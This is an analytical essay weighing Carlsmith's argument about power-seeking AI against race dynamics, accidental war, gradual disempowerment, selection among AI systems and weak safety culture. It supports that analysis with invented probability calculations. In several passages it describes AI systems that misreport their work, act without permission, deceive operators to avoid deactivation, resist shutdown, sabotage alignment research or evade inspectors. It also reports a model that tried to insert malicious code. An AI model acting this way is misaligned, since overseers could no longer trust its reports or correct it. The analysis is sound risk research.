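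The number of developers also matters. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5 percent chance of deploying a system that goes on to seek power, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. These figures are invented, and real developers are not independent, since they share methods and watch one another. But the calculation shows how a low risk from each developer can add up to a high overall risk. Carlsmith adds that developers who spend less on alignment may advance faster, in which case the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems.

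An AI race would not inevitably cause safety standards to collapse. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, but Carlsmith observes that they do not compete by abandoning safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces prevent it. How much a race raises the probability of premise 4 therefore depends on whether AI companies face similar constraints.

### When the developer saw it coming

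Premise 4 covers only power-seeking that the designers did not intend. This condition is hard to apply when they thought power-seeking was likely and deployed the system anyway. In footnote 53, Carlsmith counts such power-seeking as unintended, but admits that this choice "isn't particularly principled".

If foreseen power-seeking counted as intended, a company could exempt its model from premise 4 just by finding out that the model was likely to seek power, which would make no one safer. Suppose two companies release identical models. One has tested its model thoroughly and puts the chance of serious power-seeking at 60 percent. The other has hardly tested its model and thinks the chance is negligible. If both models then took over data centres and resisted shutdown, only the second company's model would satisfy premise 4, because only that company had failed to foresee the power-seeking.

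Every case in which developers knowingly gamble would be excluded in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 65 percent Carlsmith gives premise 4 comes from developers who expect the power-seeking. Excluding those cases would lower premise 4 to 32.5 percent and the final estimate from 5.1 to about 2.6 percent. The other 2.6 percent would still be a risk, but it would count as a separate route to catastrophe through the race, in which AI systems take power exactly as they do in his scenario. Premise 3 also contains the word "unintended", so it would need the same adjustment.

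His choice is easier to defend than he suggests, because people ordinarily distinguish an aim from an expected side effect. If a developer releases a risky system for the revenue, any power-seeking is a side effect, since the plan would work at least as well without it. An army that orders a system to seize an enemy's communications intends the seizure, because its plan depends on it. By this test, nearly all the reckless deployment that a race encourages falls under premise 4.

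Some cases are still hard to classify. A trading firm might tell a system to make money by any means and not care whether it breaks into other firms' computers. The firm's plan does not depend on the break-ins, but it is hard to say the system has the wrong objective when it is doing what the firm asked. Carlsmith suggests that, if necessary, people could stop talking about alignment and focus on unintended or catastrophic behaviour. When estimating the risk, counting these cases once matters more than deciding what to call them.

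### A 10 percent chance of extinction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rational leaders may knowingly risk everyone's lives. In their military example, leaders might give their weapons more autonomy if they estimate that doing so carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could end in extinction, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war.

A short calculation shows what such a leader must believe. Let victory be worth 1, defeat 0 and extinction −E, and assume that going ahead wins the war unless it ends in extinction. The expected values are:

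Go ahead: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−E) = 0.9 − 0.1E

Hold back: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

Going ahead is better when 0.9 − 0.1E is greater than 0.01, which means E is below 8.9. So the leader will take the risk unless going from defeat to extinction is at least 8.9 times as bad as going from victory to defeat.

A leader who counts only national losses may put E below 8.9. Suppose the country has 100 million people, the leader counts only deaths, and victory would kill no one while defeat would kill 20 million. Extinction would then kill another 80 million compatriots, four times as many as defeat, so E is 4 and the leader goes ahead. If the leader counted all 8 billion people in the world, E would be 399, and going ahead would be a terrible choice.

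On these assumptions, a leader who counts only compatriots will go ahead if defeat would kill more than about a tenth of them. A leader who counts everyone will go ahead only if defeat would kill more than about 800 million people, more than the population of any country except India and China. Neither figure includes the future generations that extinction would prevent, and Carlsmith thinks the greatest harms of misaligned power-seeking fall on the long-term future.

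It is also doubtful that going ahead wins the war, because the enemy can do the same. Suppose two equal sides each have an even chance of winning if they make the same choice, and a side that holds back alone has a 1 percent chance. Both figures assume that humanity survives. Each side's weapons programme carries its own 10 percent risk of extinction, and both sides set E at 3. The table gives the expected value for one side.

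| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.50 | −0.29 |
| **Go ahead** | 0.59 | −0.17 |

Each side does better by going ahead, whatever its rival does. But if both go ahead, each gets −0.17, whereas each would get 0.50 if both held back. The chance of extinction rises to 19 percent, and neither side becomes more likely to win. Hendrycks and colleagues have this kind of collective action problem in mind when they say that an arms race benefits nobody.

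Carlsmith accepts that some people would run such risks, especially in war, though he doubts that they would knowingly accept overwhelming odds of their own death. He notes that people have often risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery. If the weapons then sought power, the case would fall under premise 4. In another version of the example, a deadly pathogen might leak from automated bioweapons research, which could happen without any AI seeking power.

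### Weaker correction after warning signs

People may notice and fix the problem even after a dangerous system is in use. Carlsmith expects early, fairly weak systems to seek power clumsily enough for people to catch them, in episodes he calls "warning shots". The July 2026 incident, in which a model tried to get malicious code into a real software project, looks like a warning shot.

A good response to early warnings could prevent trillion-dollar failures altogether, which is one of his main reasons for giving premise 4 a 35 percent chance of being false. Premise 5 covers the case where the response is not good enough and people have to stop much larger failures from spreading.

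Warnings can fail to help even without a race. A developer that penalises a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting when they will be caught. Warnings may therefore become rarer while the underlying problem remains, and people could easily mistake that for progress.

A race adds the problem that someone may carry on despite known risks. Carlsmith thinks companies could go on using existing systems even after nearly all the responsible developers know that those systems are prone to seek power. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions remained a serious problem decades later.

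Competition also weakens the people trying to correct the problem. Safe methods may cost more or produce less capable systems, a penalty that researchers call an alignment tax. People will probably need well-behaved AI systems to help them find and contain the dangerous ones. If safe methods have made the well-behaved systems slower or weaker, the defenders start at a disadvantage. Rapid automation, which a race also encourages, would give a hostile system more factories, weapons and power grids to take over.

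Past restraint with other technologies also gives grounds for hope. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have predicted more use and wider spread of nuclear weapons than had occurred by 2021. He also says that people have largely refrained from human cloning. The nuclear case is more encouraging because the countries involved were rivals with strong military reasons to build more. But states could often observe what others were doing, which may be harder with software.

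### One cause, several premises

Carlsmith's credences already take competition into account. The invented figures in the right-hand column below illustrate how those credences might change if the race were fiercer than he expected.

| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | With a fiercer race (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% |
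| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 80% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 55% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **9.8%** |

The product nearly doubles, although no single premise rises by more than 15 percentage points. Premise 3 stays at 40 percent to keep the example simple. If the shortage of time for alignment raised Premise 3 to 50 percent, the product would be about 12 percent.

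Changing only premise 2 would raise the total to 5.8 percent, changing only premise 4 to 6.3 percent, and changing only premise 5 to 7.1 percent. Changing all three adds 4.6 percentage points, because each increase multiplies the others. A reader who judged the premises one at a time might reasonably call each change minor and miss the combined effect.

A reader can also underestimate the race's effect by treating the premises as less connected than they are, the bias that Carlsmith warns about. Suppose you give even odds to a fierce race, with the invented figures above, and a mild one, in which premises 2, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 70, 50 and 25 percent. The averages are 80, 65 and 40 percent, the same as the credences in the original argument, and multiplying them by the credences for the other three premises gives 5.1 percent.

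The correct total is 6.0 percent, the average of 9.8 percent if the race is fierce and 2.2 percent if it is mild. The earlier calculation was wrong because it used the same even odds of a fierce race for every premise. If strong incentives exist and high-impact failures have happened, the race is probably fierce, so the chance of disempowerment should be higher. In this example, the correct figure for premise 5, given the earlier premises, is about 45 percent instead of 40.

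The correction is small here because the two races are fairly similar. It would be larger if a fierce race made all the premises nearly certain and a mild one made them all unlikely. Good regulation or an international agreement could also make several premises less likely at once, so its full benefit is easy to overlook.

### What companies did in 2026

On competitive pressure, Hendrycks and colleagues accept that many people at AI companies care about safety, but write that these values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". Events in the autumn of 2026 give some reason to doubt this claim.

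*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without permission or turn to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

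This is direct evidence that a company in a race will not always deploy a more capable system despite known faults. It also supports the view that ordinary testing can catch some alignment problems in advance. Anyone who had assumed that competition makes it impossible to hold back a faulty system should assign premise 4 a lower probability.

The case was not a severe test, though. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel the model. Carlsmith is more worried about systems whose faults do not make them less useful. OpenAI also had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the company's pace of releases as "breakneck". It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. By November it had released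 GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). The company gave up a month or two, much less than it would lose by withdrawing from the race. Zeff also called the decision "a rare case" among major developers.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

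As in the calculation about the two armies, each side would do better if both held back, but neither wants to hold back alone, so a company that fears the outcome has good reason to seek an agreement. If the proposal worked, it would give developers more time for alignment, make reckless deployment less tempting and leave more time to respond to warnings. That would make premises 3, 4 and 5 all less likely.

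An agreement also needs a measure that everyone trusts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous, and its rivals would have little reason to trust it.

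Development was speeding up while the companies discussed limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

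The acceleration METR found would leave people less time to solve safety problems, though competition may not have caused it, since a company without rivals could also use AI to speed up its work. If capabilities advance twice as fast, then by the time developers solve a safety problem that takes two years of research, AI systems will have advanced as far as they would have in four years at the old pace. Carlsmith names this kind of AI-driven acceleration as one of the main ways correction could fail. AI might also speed up alignment research, and he thinks it will probably have to, but this would improve safety only if alignment research kept pace with capabilities.

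Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That may well have been the safer choice, but it also left regulators and rival companies with less evidence about how much time they have to respond.

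## Which race hazards need no power-seeking AI?

An AI race could also lead to catastrophe without any AI seeking power. Two automated militaries could start a war by mistake, or people could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. Competition among AI systems could spread harmful traits, even in systems too simple to have a concept of power.

### Accidental war

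Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story in which military officers first ask AI systems for advice on an enemy's arms and strategy. The advice is better than their own, so they give the systems more influence. Then a new technology makes surprise attacks faster and harder to detect. The officers fear that an enemy could cripple their forces before anyone ordered a response, so they let the systems retaliate without approval. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer every country to automate less, but they do not trust their rivals to hold back.

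A system in country A mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back immediately. Country B's systems retaliate, country A's respond, and the war is over before anyone works out how it began.

One error is enough to start the war in this story. Country A's system has the objective its designers gave it, which is to retaliate if the enemy attacks, but it falsely believes the enemy has attacked. Like the AI stock-market trader in Carlsmith's example, it is mistaken but not misaligned. Country B's system then responds to a real attack as its designers intended. Premise 4 would therefore be false even if both were APS systems and the war killed hundreds of millions of people.

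Suppose A's developers had rewarded the system for never missing an attack and barely penalised false alarms, so that it learned to launch on weak evidence. Its objective would then be faulty, but it still would not be seeking power, and the war would still be a separate route to catastrophe. But if the system locked out the officers who tried to stand it down, so that it could keep retaliating, premise 4 would apply.

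Carlsmith argues that people can more easily stop a system that does not seek power. Accidental war is a difficult case for this view because, although the systems might obey an order to stop, nobody would have time to give it.

### What Petrov and the Flash Crash show

Hendrycks and colleagues support the story with two historical cases. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Soviet protocol was to treat such a report as a real attack. Petrov judged the report to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. A rare technical malfunction had caused it.

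In the Petrov case, a real warning system reported an attack that was not happening, and one person's doubt kept the report from going any further. The case is good evidence that warning systems can raise false alarms, but weaker evidence that a false alarm would lead to a nuclear counterstrike. Hendrycks and colleagues think a counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had told his superiors, but his superiors might have had doubts too.

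People are not always the safer choice, either. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the captain and the political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. On most submarines their consent would have been enough. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it.

Whether automation makes war more likely depends on how often the machines raise false alarms and how often people catch them. Suppose two countries each have a warning system with a 1 percent chance per year of a serious false alarm, and their officers catch 95 percent of these. All the figures are invented. Two systems running for 50 years make 100 system-years, so the chance of an accidental war is:

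With officers: 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Without officers: 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Engineers would have to make false alarms 20 times rarer to bring the risk back down to 5 percent without the officers. Better AI might achieve that. But militaries in a race are automating for speed, and they cannot use a real nuclear attack to test how well a system tells attacks from false alarms.

The other case is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another and turned ordinary market movements into a crash. About a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes. That loss is about the size of the threshold in premise 4, but it doesn't satisfy the premise because none of the algorithms was seeking power over people.

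The crash shows that automated systems can amplify a small disturbance before people have time to intervene, as the middle of the war scenario requires. It is a poor guide to how such a war would end, because share prices recovered quickly and a missile strike can't be reversed. Trading algorithms also respond to one another all day, whereas retaliation systems would act only after one of them detected an attack, so they would have far fewer chances to trigger each other.

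Neither case shows whether governments would let machines retaliate. On that question, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a system that the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Automatic counterattack, a much more drastic step than blocking, was only a suggestion for the future. A government that automated retaliation might hit the wrong country, because AI could help attackers hide their identity.

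Accidental war could cause a catastrophe without power-seeking AI, though its likelihood depends mostly on decisions governments have yet to make. Automated arsenals would also make premise 5 more likely, because a power-seeking system could take them over.

### Work and decisions that people hand over

Dependence on AI could develop without a malfunction or a war. A company automates a department because AI does the work better and more cheaply, and its rivals follow. Business then moves too fast for people to keep up, so they hand over more decisions to AI. Eventually people have little reason to learn difficult skills, and they forget how to run the things they rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues call this enfeeblement.

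Enfeeblement resembles the outcome in premise 5, as does the earlier case of a government that can no longer run its own power stations. But enfeeblement stops fitting the premises at premise 4, because no AI has sought power.

Dependence on an AI system results from power-seeking only if the system tries to cause it. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include an AI system that tries to make people rely on it more. A company's AI that quietly deletes the old manuals so that nobody can replace it is seeking power. But the company could become just as dependent without any power-seeking by the AI if its staff stopped reading the manuals.

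In the machine-learning conference paper *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could lose control in this way, even if AI improves only gradually. They call this gradual disempowerment. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a practical reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI did the work and produced the revenue, that reason would weaken.

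They describe similar changes in other parts of society. People would lose their wages and their part in economic decisions. AI would produce more and more of what they read and watch. Officials would rely on AI to draft and carry out the law, and the state could run efficiently with little participation from voters. Each change could speed up the others. For instance, if people admired AI, it would be easier to automate the civil service, and companies that no longer employed anyone could press for laws that suited them.

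### Would everyone lose power?

Davidson (2025), in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, agrees that wages might disappear but doubts that people would lose control of the economy. They would still own companies and other assets, AI systems could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. People with money would also decide which films and books sold, whoever made them.

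He does expect many people to lose influence to other people. The heads of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if researchers had solved alignment, everyone losing power would be about ten times less likely than a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

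Defenders of the gradual account reply that legal ownership does not guarantee control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. An AI system in a ministry might likewise serve the ministry as an institution, and the minister would merely sign what it produced. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. Wage earners who lose their savings can earn more, but people who live entirely on investments cannot.

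The example of the king shows that someone can keep a title and lose the power that went with it. But the English monarchy lost much of its power through civil war and revolution, to opponents who wanted that power for themselves. If the AI systems did not want power, owners who noticed they were losing control should find it easier to keep it than Charles I did. The gradual account therefore has to explain why owners would not notice, or would not try to keep control.

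Davidson suggests one such hazard. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models for particular customers. The products that sell best flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. People come to believe it is fine for AI systems to spend a growing share of the world's resources on their own projects, even worthless ones. Some customers still want truthful systems, but the others take their warnings as an insult. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

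Davidson's main objection to gradual disempowerment is that its convincing forms either require misalignment or end with a few people holding power. But a scenario is separate from Carlsmith's argument as long as it doesn't involve misaligned power-seeking. Davidson's own example meets this condition, because its AI systems are misaligned but do not seek power. His criticism gives a reason to think gradual disempowerment is less likely, but it doesn't make the scenario part of Carlsmith's argument.

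Carlsmith also doubts that such moderate misalignment would last. People could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years. If those systems made no progress, some of them might be secretly sabotaging the work, and premise 4 would probably cover the result. The researcher Andrew Critch wants the field to concentrate on many people delegating to many AI systems. Carlsmith disagrees, and says he would feel substantially better if developers could reliably align AI systems with their own intentions.

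Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback between economy, culture and state, but Jedlička reads this feedback as only ever making matters worse. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

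This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. How much opposition lowers the risk depends on when it comes. Workers can pressure an employer by striking only while the employer needs them, so they have the most influence early on, when the danger is hardest to see. Opposition may also do damage. Jedlička thinks the most consequential disruption might come from conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI, before the technology had transformed society.

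### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition among AI systems works like natural selection. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants multiply faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, because developers build different systems, base the next generation on the successful ones, and make more copies of those that sell.

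Competition can spread a trait that nobody set out to create, as social media shows. A platform tries several recommendation algorithms and keeps the ones that hold users' attention longest, so the most addictive ones survive. Rival platforms copy them or lose users.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to favour "selfish" traits, meaning traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense. The word covers very different kinds of behaviour.

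| "Selfish" behaviour | Is it misaligned power-seeking? |
|---|---|
| A system automates a task and puts people out of work. | No, if it is only doing the task. |
| An AI manager dismisses thousands of workers to save money. | No, if the company wanted savings. |
| A companion is so charming that people refuse to switch it off. | Only if it charms them in order to stay on. |
| A system deceives its operators to avoid deactivation. | Yes, if this results from problems with its objectives. |

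In the automation example from the paper on the four sources of risk, a system may be selfish without even knowing what a human is. Such a system lacks the strategic awareness that premise 1 requires, so premise 4 cannot apply to it. The influence of such systems may still grow as companies install more of them, even though the systems don't plan it.

Selection could also produce systems that do plan. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI that must never break the law with one that must not get caught breaking it. The second has more options and may earn more money, so companies may make more copies of it. If it understands its situation well enough to deceive regulators and resist shutdown, premises 3 and 4 cover the danger.

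This gives the power-seeking argument some of the support that Thorstad found missing. Counting possible rewards cannot show which values AI systems will have, but competition might favour values that lead to power-seeking.

But we can't infer from Lewontin's conditions which traits will spread. The conditions also hold when breeders select dogs for friendliness over generations. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI systems. He also discusses the objection that humans seek power because evolution often rewarded it, and that developers could train AI systems not to. OpenAI selected against dishonesty, one of the traits that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest than earlier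 ones.

They answer that people have only nominal influence over selection, because customers choose what is convenient, companies must sell it to them, and AI systems will eventually decide how to build and modify other AI systems.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 percent of the AI systems in use are willing to deceive people, and that in each product generation companies make 20 percent more copies of each deceptive system than of each honest one. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems then grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, so deceptive systems make up about half of the total after 25 generations.

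If inspectors find and remove a quarter of the deceptive systems in every generation, the factor becomes 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, and the deceptive systems die out. If they remove only a tenth, the factor is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and deceptive systems still reach half of the total, after about 60 generations. The inspectors have to remove more than a sixth to reverse the trend.

Even if the pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is real, people could overcome it if they recognised the harmful traits often enough. But inspection is also a form of selection. The deceptive systems that remain will be the ones best at passing inspection, so inspectors who catch a quarter of them at first may catch fewer later.

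Natural selection therefore contributes to the risk from power-seeking AI when it produces power-seekers. When it spreads systems that merely make people dependent, it belongs to a separate route to catastrophe and is one explanation of how gradual disempowerment could happen. An estimate of the risk of gradual disempowerment already covers this case, so adding a figure for natural selection would count the same risk twice.

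### Could the premises include ceded power?

Premise 5 could instead be that roughly all of humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems, whether the systems seek it or people give it up. Premise 6 would then be that this loss is an existential catastrophe. These changes would cover enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment, but not accidental war, in which AI systems destroy a great deal without necessarily ending up in control of anything.

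After the change, premise 5 could be true when premise 4 was false, so multiplying the six credences would no longer give the total risk. One would have to estimate the risks from seized power and ceded power separately and add them. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose there is a 4 percent chance that people permanently cede power by 2070 without any AI seizing it, and that half of those cases would be existential catastrophes. Ceded power would then add 2 percentage points to Carlsmith's 5.1 percent.

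The credence for premise 6 would also fall, from 95 to about 76 percent. Adding the 4 percent for ceded power to Carlsmith's 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment gives 9.4 percent, of which about 7.1 percentage points would be existential catastrophes.

Carlsmith's premise concerns disempowerment that humanity did not intend, and he allows that sharing power with AI systems may be the right path if people choose it knowingly. Davidson goes further and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

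It is hard to say what anyone chose when handovers are gradual. Thousands of companies may each intend to automate their accounts department without anyone intending humanity to lose control of the economy. In Carlsmith's premises, "unintended" refers to what designers wanted a system to do. In the new version it would have to refer to what humanity wanted overall, which is much harder to establish.

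The argument would also lose much of its explanation for why AI control might be permanent. Instrumental convergence suggests that AI systems that had seized power would resist anyone who tried to take it back. People who have ceded power face no such resistance, so something else has to stop them from reclaiming it. The argument would need different evidence too, because a test in which a model resists shutdown makes premise 4 more likely but is little evidence of whether a tax office could still work without its software.

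It would be clearer to leave Carlsmith's premises alone and set out a second argument beside them:

1. AI systems will do most important work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Competition will lead people to hand over that work and the decisions that go with it.
3. People will become unable or unwilling to take back control, although no AI system is resisting them.
4. The institutions that AI systems run will stop serving human interests.
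5. The result will be an existential catastrophe.

None of these steps requires strategic awareness or power-seeking. Jedlička's criticism applies mainly to steps 2 and 3, because people may organise against the handover or reverse it. Davidson's applies mainly to steps 3 and 4, because owners with truthful advisers would have the means and the motive to keep institutions working for them, even if not for everyone. Anyone adding this argument's probability to Carlsmith's total would need to count only the futures in which no AI system had already seized power.

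## Do lab accidents and weak safety culture match any premise?

None of the six premises mentions lab accidents or weak safety culture. Hendrycks and colleagues cover both under organizational risks, the danger that a company could cause a disaster through carelessness even if it had no rivals. Weak safety culture is a condition that can last for years, and it makes premises 4 and 5 more likely to be true. Accidents are individual events that vary too much for one answer to cover them all.

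### What a careless company changes

The phrase "safety culture" became common after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. In a company with a strong safety culture, people see safety as one of the aims of their work and can raise concerns without fearing for their jobs. People treat safety as a formality when the culture is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI developers may have inherited bad habits from universities, where researchers are under pressure to publish, and from start-ups that pride themselves on moving fast.

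Suppose two companies own identical models that seek power in response to a few rare inputs. One spends months searching for such inputs and lets any engineer who finds one halt the release. The other runs its usual tests and starts selling the model. Only the second company has deployed a power-seeking system, so its carelessness has made premise 4 more likely.

Carelessness also matters after release, because it slows correction. Staff who have heard hundreds of false alarms may ignore a real one (alarm fatigue). Managers may keep an incident quiet, so other companies don't know to check their own systems. A failure that people could have contained in a week then has months to spread, which makes premise 5 more likely.

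A company's carelessness doesn't make alignment harder, so it gives no reason to revise premise 3. It may affect which systems look attractive to deploy, which premise 3 also mentions, because a careless company may be content with a system that a careful one would reject. But it is simplest to count this effect once, under premise 4, which covers companies' decisions about what to release.

Poor judgement about research can still delay a solution. Developers often train models on users' preferences, which reduces abusive language. Users also prefer clever assistants, so the same training improves a model's planning and programming. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a method reduces overall risk only if it improves safety relative to general capabilities, and that most organisations judge this by intuition.

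If weak safety culture raised premise 4 from 65 to 75 percent and premise 5 from 40 to 50 percent (the increases are invented), Carlsmith's overall estimate would rise from 5.1 to 7.4 percent. But his figures already allow for some carelessness. He compares misaligned APS systems to an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone. A facility storing such a virus ought to withstand a nuclear attack, a standard that nobody applies to bridges. He finds the safety record of nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons facilities, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens "very far from comforting".

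He makes this remark when discussing alignment difficulty, because high stakes leave less room for trial and error. It is at least as relevant to premise 4. If people have let pathogens escape from laboratories built to contain them, we should expect some AI developers to make similar mistakes.

### Can good management prevent accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that complex systems will have accidents even when nobody is especially careless, because nobody can foresee every way their parts will interact. In March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of some valves. The operators did not notice that an important valve was closed, which contributed to a partial meltdown.

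Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to be worse in this respect. Engineers understand reactors well and can test each component until it fails, but they do not understand much of what happens inside a large AI model. A model can also perform very well and still have serious flaws. KataGo plays Go far better than people do, yet researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want companies to try to prevent accidents and also to keep any that happen from growing into catastrophes.

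Other researchers study "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous systems for years with very few disasters. Their staff report small mistakes, investigate near misses, imagine unlikely failures and practise for surprises. Their record suggests that management can achieve more than Perrow's theory predicts.

This disagreement affects which premises better safety culture would make less likely. If Perrow is right, some bad systems will get out whatever companies do, so better safety culture would mostly help contain the damage, making premise 5 less likely. If AI companies could become as reliable as a good aircraft carrier crew, premise 4 would become less likely too.

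The comparison with carriers has a weakness, though, because AI companies may get less practice. A carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times in much the same way, and usually survives its mistakes and learns from them. An AI company may train its most capable model only once, and the next model will behave differently. Carlsmith adds that a system able to copy itself could become harder to stop as its power grows, so a company might not get a second attempt.

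The usual remedy for unreliable safeguards is to use several. Safety researchers compare them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a hazard gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. An AI company might combine red teaming (people attacking the system to find its weaknesses) with information security and software that flags unusual behaviour.

Suppose a company has four safeguards and each misses a tenth of dangerous faults. If the misses are independent, the chance that a fault gets past all four is:

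0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that nine companies in ten have a strong culture, and their safeguards each miss 5 percent of faults. The tenth company has a weak culture, and its safeguards miss 55 percent. The average safeguard still misses a tenth, but the chance that a fault gets past all four is now:

0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.0092, or about 1 in 110

The figures are invented, but they show why it is misleading to treat safety culture as one more layer of defense, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Almost all the risk in the example comes from the tenth company, because a company that doesn't care about safety will run its red team badly, ignore its alarms and neglect its security all at once.

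### The overruled risk officer

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate weak safety culture with a story about a company that has hired a chief risk officer only because regulations require one. The officer warns that the company's latest model shows worrying hacking ability and that its safeguards won't be strong enough for the next one. The other executives reply that competitors do much less and that the safeguards will improve before release. The officer reluctantly approves the plan.

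A few months after the release, police arrest an inexperienced hacker who used the model to attack a large bank. The attack failed, but it got further than any before it. The company blocks the kind of help the hacker received and changes nothing else. When the officer asks for a delay before the next model, the chief executive answers that last time turned out fine.

The officer resigns but cannot criticise the company in public, because all employees have signed an agreement not to. A more agreeable successor approves the next model. A month after its release, terrorists use it to break into government systems and steal nuclear and biological secrets. Officials detect the theft too late to stop the secrets from spreading.

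The chief executive's reasoning would be poor even if nothing had gone wrong the first time. Suppose the executive and the officer think the risk of disaster from each release is equally likely to be 2 percent or 20 percent. The probability of a safe release is 98 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second, so one safe release should lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50 to about 45 percent. The bank attack in the story was a near miss, which should have raised that confidence instead.

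No AI system seeks power in this story. The model helps the people who use it, and premise 4 could be false. But the people in those meetings could also have released a model that deceived its developers, if the officer had warned about deception instead of hacking. Weak safety culture can therefore contribute to a catastrophe caused by misaligned power-seeking, and it can also lead to catastrophe without any such power-seeking.

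Weak safety culture should not have its own figure in an estimate of total risk, because it harms people only through something else, such as a thief, a faulty machine or a power-seeking system.

### Harm before release

Premise 4 is about deployed systems, which seems to exclude accidents during development. Carlsmith's definition of deployment is broader than commercial release. He counts a system as deployed when it leaves its test environment and gains influence over the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. He acknowledges that this often happens gradually.

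A company's own use of a model can therefore count as deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used for long tasks before any release. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access while it designed new ones. Even with no customers, a model like this could have great influence if it ran important research or managed a data centre.

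Carlsmith also considers "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains power although nobody chose to release it. He doesn't explicitly say that premise 4 includes such cases, but it would be odd to leave them out. A model that did a trillion dollars of damage would then count if the company had released it, but not if it had escaped from testing the day before.

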